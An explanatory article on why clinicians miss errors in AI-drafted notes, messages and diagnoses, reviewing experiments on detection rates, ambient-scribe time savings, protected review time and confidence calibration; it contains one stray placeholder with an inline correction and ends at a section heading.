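# Helping clinicians catch AI errors: confidence cues, change-rate monitoring, deliberate provocations and other safeguards for human review

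## Why clinicians miss errors in AI output, and what has been proposed

In clinician review, a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks an AI system's output before it affects a patient. The output may be a drafted note or message, a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation, which the clinician accepts, edits or rejects. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Review protects patients only if the clinician notices when the output is wrong, and in experiments clinicians often miss the errors.

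One kind of review is checking a clinical note drafted by an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the consultation. At the end of an appointment, a family doctor might skim the note, change a word and sign, because the next patient is waiting. If the note has the wrong dose or leaves out chest pain that the patient mentioned in passing, she has to rely mainly on her memory of the conversation to notice. This task has spread quickly. In April 2024 Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Alex Smith on the GeriPal podcast that 40 of the busiest outpatient doctors there used an AI scribe. When he spoke to Smith again at the end of 2025, every UCSF doctor had access to one, and the hundred or so human scribes UCSF used to hire were gone.

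AI systems also draft replies to the messages patients send through a hospital's website, and the clinician can send the draft as it stands, edit it or start again. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. To check a draft, the clinician has to compare it with what the patient wrote. For example, if a patient writes that her leg has swollen up since a long flight, a polite, well-organised reply that ignores the possibility of a blood clot looks fine when read on its own.

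On a hospital ward, a clinician may use AI output without having to sign anything. Suppose a physician has a patient with a fever and puzzling blood results, and the screen shows an AI system's leading diagnosis with a paragraph of reasoning. She has plenty of evidence from the chart and the patient, but she has read the AI's diagnosis before weighing that evidence, and she has to decide how much the diagnosis should count.

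### Automation bias and vigilance decrement

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before hospitals adopted AI, and two of their ideas are most relevant to why clinicians miss AI errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Vigilance decrement is the decline in attention during long monitoring tasks in which errors are rare.

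Automation bias and vigilance decrement are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Automation bias can distort a single decision, even the first of the day, while vigilance decrement sets in over a long run of uneventful outputs. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it will do little for a rested one who reads a plausible diagnosis and stops looking for another. AHRQ, the US federal agency that funds research on healthcare quality, describes two habits of mind that add to the problem. People struggle to think past the most obvious solution once they have seen it (functional fixedness), and they look less closely at an answer that agrees with what they already suspected (confirmation bias).

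AHRQ points out that automation bias is also strongest under time pressure and heavy workload. Those same conditions lead hospitals to buy AI tools. Some of the time a tool saves may be time the clinician would otherwise have spent reading carefully.

The less obvious claim is that a better AI can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Wachter gave Smith a simple version of the argument. Nobody would use an AI that was right half the time, and an AI that was always right would need no checking. For the foreseeable future, he thought, the tools would be right perhaps 85 to 95% of the time, which is often enough to earn a doctor's trust and not often enough to deserve it on every case. (The percentages are his illustration and not a measurement.)

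As errors become rarer, careful reading takes the same effort on every draft but finds an error less often. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the errors that remain, as happens when people search images for rare targets. Experience teaches reviewers, correctly, that the tool is usually right, so they trust it even when the draft in front of them contains an error.

The errors that remain also tend to be plausible. Wachter told Smith that his colleague Sarah Murray, UCSF's chief health AI officer, asked GPT-3.5 to write to an insurer for approval of apixaban, a blood thinner, for a patient with insomnia. The request was absurd, but the letter referred to clinical experience and a growing literature, and was so well written that Murray searched the medical literature to make sure she had missed nothing. Six months later, GPT-4 rejected the same request as a mistake. Reviewers of the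 newer model no longer see that error, so they have one less reminder that the model can be badly wrong.

Clinicians' skills may also fade. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency at reading scans without the software. It also describes the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. This is a particular problem for the family doctor with the ambient scribe, who checks the note against her memory of the consultation and may remember less because she did not write the note.

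Most of this reasoning comes from research on other kinds of automation. It plausibly applies to AI output, but none of the three experiments described next varied the AI's error rate to test whether reviewers caught a smaller share of errors as errors became rarer.

### How many errors reviewers caught

The most direct evidence on AI-drafted messages comes from Biro and colleagues, who published their experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician saw 18 messages of the sort that patients send through a portal, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error that mattered. Medical Economics lists them:

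- a misspelt medication name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that passed over urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

Each of these errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four, according to PLACEHOLDER.

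*Correction: the placeholder in the last sentence is my slip. It should read "PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*". The section continues from there.*

PcMED Project reports that in the survey afterwards, 95% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload and 75% that they were safe to use.

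Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edit. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found what mattered, which is important in live use, where editing is common. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots made little use of AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, covered in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context.

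Biro and colleagues suggested that vigilance decrement may have contributed to the missed errors, because most of the drafts were sound, but their experiment cannot show whether it did. The experiment was also small, and every physician worked from drafts, so it is unknown how many would have made the same mistakes writing unaided.

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the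 physicians received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large.

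Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group working without advice, so the gap between groups combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Some evidence points the other way. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed final decisions more than human advice did. The distinction matters for the remedy, because if wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, warning them about AI will achieve less than giving them an independent way to check. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant received it.

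Festor and colleagues also provide the strongest counterevidence. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw the AI's recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the six patients, and could revise the doses or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the physician had to say whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

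Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have stopped the dose. This assumption affects the results for junior doctors more, because they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. For a night shift with nobody to ask, 83% is the safer estimate.

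Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In total, they stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so about two in five of the recommendations they stopped were ones the researchers considered sound. Some of these decisions may reflect reasonable disagreement, since doctors have no agreed best dose in sepsis. Still, a detection rate (the share of clinically significant errors that the reviewer catches) means little without the number of good outputs the reviewer rejected.

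These physicians had several advantages over those answering messages, which help explain why they did so much better. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The physicians were also under no time pressure, committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, and were then asked directly whether to stop it.

Explanations seem to have done little to help clinicians spot errors. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of the 38 physicians, showed that they glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the AI's explanations or return significantly more to the patient's data. In a separate study of written cases, clinicians were still misled by a biased model even when its explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant features, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could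 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### What has been proposed

Aviation went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilot shifted pilots from flying the plane to monitoring it. AHRQ says that pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skill, and that the industry responded with more transparent systems, clearer accountability and different training.

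Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) addressed the problem in a short *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. According to AHRQ's summary, they argued that human vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and suggested design strategies to make it more effective. Wachter told Smith that having the doctor read everything over is an inherently unsafe system because "humans suck at that". He has since noted that in some studies AI alone did better than AI with a human. Some critics would not rely on clinician review at all.

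Proposals for making review work fall into six groups:

- Hospitals can protect the time that review needs, so that careful reading does not compete with the next patient.
- Software can show a confidence cue, a number, colour, highlight or phrase that shows how likely an output is to be right, which helps only if its calibration is good (of outputs marked 80%, about 80% are right).
- Cognitive forcing requires the clinician to reason, for example by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, much as Smith's teachers had him fold the computer's reading of a heart tracing out of sight.
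- Managers can track the change rate, the share of AI outputs that a clinician edits, rejects or overrides before they take effect, and ask how many are meaningful changes that correct clinical content.
- Hospitals can insert planted errors, known mistakes that test whether the reviewer catches them and that somebody removes before they can affect care.
- A further AI system can check the output itself, or monitor how clinicians review it.

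Planted errors and prompts to think are both deliberate provocations: somebody puts them in the reviewer's path on purpose to make them look harder.

### A worked example

These measures are easier to compare using a hypothetical clinic that receives 1,000 AI drafts a week. Of these, 5% contain a clinically significant error, one that could change a patient's care if nobody corrects it. The clinicians' detection rate is 30%, so each week they catch 15 of the 50 errors and miss 35.

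**Errors passed = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 35

The 30% is close to the one-third of faulty drafts that physicians dealt with in the message experiment, while the 5% is just a round number.

Halving the error rate to 2.5% would cut missed errors to 17.5 a week. To get the same result from better review, the clinic would have to raise its detection rate from 30% to 65%.

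The formula also shows that a more reliable AI can reduce the number of errors that pass even if clinicians become complacent. If the error rate halves and clinicians relax so much that they catch nothing, 25 errors pass, still fewer than the original 35. Complacency does the most harm where reviewers had been catching most errors. In a clinic whose reviewers catch 83%, as in the intensive care simulation, 8.5 errors pass. If the error rate halves there and detection falls to 60%, 10 errors pass, and patients are slightly worse off with the better tool.

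The formula treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out good drafts that a reviewer makes worse. The detection rate is its hardest term to estimate. Clinicians in the invented clinic catch an error in one of every 67 drafts, and nothing on the screen shows them the errors they missed. Managers see 15 corrections a week, but they would see the same number if only 20 errors had arisen and the clinicians had caught three quarters of them.

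## Protecting the time that careful review needs

Hospitals buy ambient scribes largely to save clinicians time. Letting clinicians spend some of that time on checking is an obvious way to improve review, but it can also be used for another appointment. Suppose a scribe saves a family doctor half an hour of writing a day. Her manager notices that she finishes earlier and adds a patient to her list, so she has one more note to check and less time for checking. Everyone notices if she runs late and the waiting room fills, but if she keeps to time by only glancing at her notes before signing them, nothing appears to have gone wrong. A wrong dose in one of those notes may not be discovered until weeks later in another clinic, if at all.

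American health systems typically pay physicians a base salary plus a bonus based on work relative value units, the points that each billed service earns. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) puts a short, simple office visit at 1.30 units and a long, complex one at 2.80. Careful reading of a draft earns no units of its own, so a physician on this kind of contract has a reason to fill the saved time with visits even if no manager asks her to.

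In *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) describe a process they call incentive conversion, in which administrators use the time that automation saves to raise production targets. They also argue that clinicians have a limited "verification budget", the mental effort they are willing to put into checking the tool's output. When checking takes more effort than that, they argue, clinicians stop trusting the tool altogether.

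The evidence for both ideas is thin. Atiku and Olakotan analysed 39 extracts from five Reddit discussions, where people with a grievance are more likely to post. One clinician described a job that came with AI tools and an expectation of eventually seeing at least 21 patients a day. Such posts suggest that incentive conversion happens in some places, but Atiku and Olakotan acknowledge that they cannot say how often. Clinicians who run out of patience with checking may also keep using the tool and read less, rather than reject it. That would be worse for patients than abandoning the scribe, which a manager would notice.

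Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that because the hospital introduced the scribe to save time, slow and careful reading starts to look like a fault in the workflow. They did not measure this effect, but their argument fits AHRQ's point that automation bias is strongest under time pressure.

### How much time ambient scribes save

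*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) was the larger of two randomised trials that *NEJM AI* published that year. It assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians with Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2%). Physicians with DAX reduced theirs by 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably understate the time saved in visits where the scribe was used.

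The other trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. It gave 66 clinicians the Abridge scribe in three waves, in random order, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) a day after the researchers excluded the most extreme 0.5% of observations. These clinicians had agreed in advance to use the scribe and used it heavily (median 71%), which may explain why the saving was clearer than in the larger trial.

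Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* gave the Wisconsin saving as 30 minutes a day. The extra ten minutes matter because, over 20 notes, they come to 30 seconds a note, a large part of the time a careful reading takes.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe, and compared the change in adopters' working time with the change among non-adopters over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), a 10% reduction, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall, a 3% reduction.

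Time savings varied widely. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and they saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes, while surgical specialists saved only 7. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so adopters may include a disproportionate number of those who expected to benefit most.

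Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger time savings. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of scribes, cites a study of 45 clinicians in which documentation time fell by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. By contrast, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting. The difference between the two reductions suggests that the scribe saved roughly 12 seconds per note.

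Emergency physicians appear to save about as much time as the heavier outpatient users. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, or about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients if the physician used the scribe for all of them.

Replacing human scribes with AI software may give doctors more documentation work. A pilot study covered in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* found that emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The same review lists a later trial, from 2026, that compared the AI scribes DAX and Abridge, but only 18 participants completed it.

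### Where the saved time went

In the five-system study, adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week (1.7%) than they otherwise would have. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that this was worth about $167 a month per clinician at Medicare rates. If a visit takes 20 minutes, the extra visits took about ten minutes a week, less than adopters saved on documentation in one full clinic day. Most of the saved time must have gone to something other than extra appointments.

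This is evidence against a strong version of incentive conversion, although none of the five systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the time checking notes for accuracy, answering messages or following up test results, but they did not measure this.

Other studies found larger increases. UCSF, one of the five systems, reported separately that its adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week (2.8%) and generated 5.8% more relative value units, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 physicians in a hospital network that introduced Abridge in stages. After physicians became eligible for the scribe, they saw five or six more patients a month and billed for about three more high-complexity visits. Their work relative value units rose by about 35 a month, or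 21%.

The 21% figure warrants some caution because the study is a working paper and its visit numbers do not fully account for the figure. Six extra visits at 2.80 units each, plus three existing visits that moved from 1.30 to 2.80, would add about 21 units. The remaining 14 units would have to come from procedures or other services that the paper does not break down.

Higher billing is relevant to review because a fuller note can justify a higher charge. Aslim and colleagues think the increase reflects care that physicians were already delivering but not recording properly. That may be right, but a draft that listed an examination the doctor never performed would raise the bill in the same way, and neither the doctor nor the hospital would have a financial reason to catch it. UCSF found that insurers rejected claims from adopters no more often than claims from other physicians. The notes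 satisfied insurers, but insurers did not see the visits, so their acceptance is little evidence of whether the notes were accurate.

A hospital can also take the saving as money. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million, and the organisation has already budgeted for a $2 million reduction based on scribe savings. Afshar and Baumann present this as good financial stewardship. It may be, but anyone who later asks for review time at UW Health will be asking for new money.

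Evidence that AI scribes reduce after-hours work is weaker than their marketing suggests. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that 263 clinicians at six health systems spent less time documenting after hours after using a scribe for 30 days. The five-system study found a reduction of 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though some alternative analyses found a significant reduction. In Wisconsin, an apparent reduction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed outliers.

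If clinicians still finish notes in the evening, they probably do some of the checking then too. Preston and colleagues warn that this delay makes omissions harder to spot, especially after several similar consultations.

### Writing time and checking time

The studies above mostly report how long clinicians spend in the note. For clinicians with a scribe, that includes reading and correcting the draft, so the reported saving already accounts for any checking they do. But it doesn't measure how thorough the checking was, and clinicians who signed every draft unread would show the largest saving.

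Time tracking inside the patient's record may also leave out some of the checking. One version of Abridge lets physicians review the draft on a phone or a separate website before sending it to the record.

In a primary care simulation, the time saved by using an AI scribe depended on what was counted. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians writing their own notes spent 36.3% of the simulated encounter on documentation, compared with 11.2% for those with an AI scribe. But total encounter time, including reviewing and editing the draft, was not significantly shorter with the scribe.

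A simple sum shows what careful review would cost. Suppose a doctor produces 20 notes a day and a careful reading takes 90 seconds:

20 notes × 90 seconds = 30 minutes

If the scribe saves her 30 minutes of writing, careful reading uses all of it, and she has no time for an extra patient. The 90 seconds is an assumption that each clinic should replace with its own measurement. An adult reading at an ordinary pace needs about that long to read 350 words without stopping to look anything up.

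The published savings already include some reading, so a clinic that wants to use them should count only the additional time that careful reading would take:

**Time left over = measured saving − notes × (careful reading time − current reading time)**

The table converts the published savings into seconds per note, assuming 20 notes a day. The last column is based on the assumption that clinicians currently read each draft for 30 seconds and would need another 60 seconds to read it carefully, which would add 20 minutes a day.

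| Study | Minutes saved per day | Seconds saved per note | Minutes left after careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, all adopters | 16.0 | 48 | −4.0 |
| Afshar and Baumann | 20.4 | 61 | 0.4 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 24.2 | 73 | 4.2 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, scribe used in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 82 | 7.3 |

On these assumptions, nobody has enough time left for a 20-minute appointment, and the average adopter in the five-system study saves slightly less time than careful review would add. The result depends on how long clinicians already spend reading each draft. If they spend 60 seconds, careful reading adds only ten minutes a day and clinicians in every row have time left over, although only those in the last row have close to a full appointment. Hospitals rarely know the current reading time, so they should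 measure it before they promise the savings.

### Setting and defending a review budget

A clinic can turn the sum into a working arrangement in five steps:

1. Time careful reading on a few dozen drafts, from several clinicians and several kinds of visit. Agree beforehand what "careful" includes: every medicine and dose, the diagnosis, the plan, and a deliberate search for anything the patient said that the draft leaves out. Time ordinary reading as well, since the formula needs both.
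2. Set a budget for each kind of item. Notes and message drafts need separate figures, and so do routine and complicated visits if the clinic sees many of both. Use the mean and not the median, because a few long notes can take up much of the day.
3. Measure the saving locally, against clinicians who do not have the scribe yet. Rolling the tool out in waves, as UW Health did, makes this fairly easy. Then subtract the review budget.
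4. Write into the rollout agreement how the clinic will divide the saving, before the scribe goes live. Review should have the first claim. The agreement should also name the person who can change appointment templates (the standard pattern of slots in a clinic day) and say how the bonus scheme will treat review time.
5. Audit the templates after three and six months. Compare the number and length of slots with those before the rollout, and check how many patients clinicians actually saw and how much they worked after hours.

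Computer logs are an imperfect way to time the first step, because they record that a note was open even if the doctor was on the phone. An observer can tell the difference, and *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a time-motion study of this general kind at Singapore General Hospital. Clinicians who know someone is watching will probably read more slowly than usual. That matters little for the estimate of careful reading time, but it will inflate the estimate of ordinary reading time. The clinic should also promise to use the timings only for the budget, because logs that monitor individual clinicians raise separate problems.

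Putting the division of saved time in writing early matters because a higher workload is hard to reverse. One clinician quoted by Atiku and Olakotan warned that once expectations rise, "it's so much harder to walk them back afterwards." Atiku and Olakotan recommend, but have not tested, contracts that reserve the saved time for recovery or better care and productivity targets that count checking as work. Where pay depends on relative value units, physicians lose money by taking a protected half-hour unless the bonus scheme credits it, so many would reasonably give it up.

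The clinic also has to decide when to schedule the review time. Adding 90 seconds to each appointment lets the doctor check the note while she remembers the conversation, but any visit that overruns will use it up. A half-hour at the end of the day is easy to see on the template and to audit, but by then she has forgotten some of what the first patient told her. A reasonable compromise is a gap of seven or eight minutes after every five patients, which adds up to the same half-hour.

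Auditing templates alone would miss some of the lost review time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the extra visits in their study may have gone into open slots or time outside the template, where counting slots would not reveal them. Clinicians can also spend protected time answering messages while it remains on the template. Asking a few of them what they did in yesterday's review gap is a quick way to find out.

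Six months may be too early to stop measuring how long clinicians spend reading AI drafts. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians accepted 80 to 90% of the draft text unchanged, and the share rose with experience over the first year. The rise could reflect better drafts, better dictation or less scrutiny. An audit at 12 months would at least show whether reading time had also fallen. Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors update their products without notice and that a hospital has no guarantee that a scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. A clinic should measure reading time again whenever drafts become noticeably longer or contain different kinds of errors.

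### Whether protected time is worth its cost

An extra appointment also helps a patient. Someone who waits two months to see a doctor about a lump may come to more harm than someone whose note contains an error. A manager who fills the saved time with appointments may be trying to shorten the waiting list, not raise revenue. Clinicians in the six-system study reported significantly better urgent access to care after 30 days with a scribe. A policy that protects review time should count any loss of access as a drawback.

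The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that an editorial accompanying the five-system study took the other side, warning that health systems which justify scribes by adding visits "risk squandering the benefits of time savings". The editorial mentioned staff retention and the avoidance of costly errors as other ways for a scribe to pay for itself. But avoided errors are harder to count than extra visits, because a hospital rarely learns which errors it avoided.

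The more serious objection is that protected time may not work. Neither the two *NEJM AI* trials nor the five-system study compared clinicians with and without protected review time, so none of them can show that it raises the detection rate. The evidence for it is indirect. The intensive care physicians who caught most of the unsafe recommendations were under no time pressure, but that was only one of their advantages. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and flawed advice still lowered their scores, so clinicians may still believe a flawed draft when they have enough time to check it.

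Good review probably requires time, but time alone is probably not enough. A clinician can't catch a missing symptom in a note she hasn't read, and training won't help if her schedule leaves her ten seconds to check it. Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable cure for over-reliance on automation. That is a reason to make time for review in the working day before issuing another reminder to check carefully.

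The value of extra review time depends on how many more errors it helps clinicians catch, and evidence on this is missing. The clinic in the worked example has 1,000 drafts a week containing 50 clinically significant errors, and its clinicians catch 30% of them. Spending an extra 60 seconds on each draft would take 1,000 minutes a week, equivalent to 50 appointments of 20 minutes. If this raised the detection rate to 65%, the clinicians would catch 17.5 more errors a week, and each extra error caught would take the time of about three appointments. If it raised the rate only to 35%, they would catch 2.5 more, and each would take the time of 20 appointments.

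Many clinics would give up three appointments to catch one serious error, but giving up 20 would be hard to defend with a long waiting list. A clinic could find out which figure is closer to the truth by giving review time to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

Dividing the saved time is harder still because clinicians want some relief themselves. In the six-system study, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and a hospital might fear losing that gain if clinicians spent the saved minutes on review. Rebecca Mishuris, who worked on the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the modest time savings are unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. If much of the relief comes from typing less and paying more attention to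 the patient, clinicians could use the saved minutes for review and still keep some of that relief.

Review would also take less time if clinicians did not have to read every draft with equal care. A follow-up note for a stable patient whose medicines have not changed may need 20 seconds, while a new prescription for a child may need three minutes. This only works if clinicians can tell beforehand which drafts are likely to be wrong.

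## Showing clinicians how confident the AI is

A confidence cue is meant to show clinicians which outputs to read slowly. If an AI scribe could mark 200 of a clinic's 1,000 weekly drafts as doubtful, and most of the errors were in those 200, doctors could read them line by line and spend less time on the rest. But doctors will probably read unmarked drafts faster than they did before there were warnings, and some of those drafts will still contain errors. A cue can therefore improve review of the drafts it marks and still leave patients worse off overall.

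### Where confidence values come from

An image classifier is software that sorts scans or photographs into categories. It calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested a breast ultrasound tool with three categories: healthy, benign and malignant. For one image, such a tool might show 4%, 11% and 85%. The percentages add up to 100 even if the image fits none of the categories.

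These percentages are often misleading. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of trust in question-answering systems, cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and make many confident predictions that are wrong. Developers can partly correct the percentages by rescaling them against cases with known answers.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for every possible next token. A developer can mark words that had a low probability. But token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. If a scribe's speech recognition mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", the model may write "50 mg" with a probability close to 100%, because "fifty" is in the transcript. A correct phrase can also get a low probability because there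 were several good ways to word it.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this answer the same way it generates the diagnosis, so both can be wrong for the same reasons. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) is about improving this kind of stated confidence in models that answer questions about medical images. In one of its examples, a model described findings that were not in the image and reasoned coherently from them to a wrong answer.

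Developers can also run a model several times and see whether the answers agree. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that identifies each pill by analysing its photograph 50 times. On each run, the software randomly switches off some of the network's connections, so the probability varies slightly. The pharmacist sees the 50 results as a histogram, with a green peak if they agree and a flat, multicoloured spread if they don't.

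The equivalent for a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same diagnosis. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for disease in the gullet, and wrong AI output sometimes led them to change their decision wrongly. The AI's own assessment was unstable in 45.8% of those cases, so a warning based on stability might have helped there but would have missed the rest.

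A prediction set is a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The developer takes several hundred past cases with a known diagnosis and finds the cut-off score at which the list includes the right diagnosis in 90% of them. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that scores above the cut-off, so an easy case might produce one name and a hard case five. The 90% is an average, and it holds only if new patients resemble the past ones. If one patient in ten is a child, the list could include the right diagnosis for 93% of adults and only 63% of children and still meet the guarantee.

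### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers group outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

**Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − average stated confidence|**

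The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, whether the AI was too confident or not confident enough. The table shows the calculation for 100 hypothetical diagnostic suggestions.

| Average stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of outputs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0.0 |
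| All | 100 | 78 | 78% | | 5.5 |

Even an error of 5.5 points can mislead a clinician. The top row contains five wrong suggestions where she would expect two or three, and these are the ones she is least likely to question.

A tool can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. In the clinic where 5% of drafts contain a clinically significant error, a scribe that marked every draft "95%" would have a calibration error of zero, but clinicians wouldn't know which drafts to read carefully. So a hospital needs to know how well the confidence values separate good outputs from bad ones. A simple measure is the share of all errors that fall in the least confident fifth of outputs, which would be about 20% if the values were random.

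Claims about the calibration of language models conflict. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (Taylor, Sangal and colleagues, 2024) says that they seem to be well calibrated after their initial training. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes output that sounds highly confident even when the model's internal certainty is low and the clinician cannot see it. Both claims could be true, because a model's internal probabilities can be reasonable even when its finished text doesn't reflect them. Further training, which teaches a model to converse, can also weaken the match between probability and accuracy. Neither paper measured calibration, and good calibration on exam questions would be weak evidence of good calibration in a scribe's notes.

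A confidence value in a note could also refer to either a single statement or the whole note, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a note contains 40 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and that errors occur independently. The chance that the whole note is right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The note would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake, even though every line showed 99% confidence.

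### Ways to display confidence

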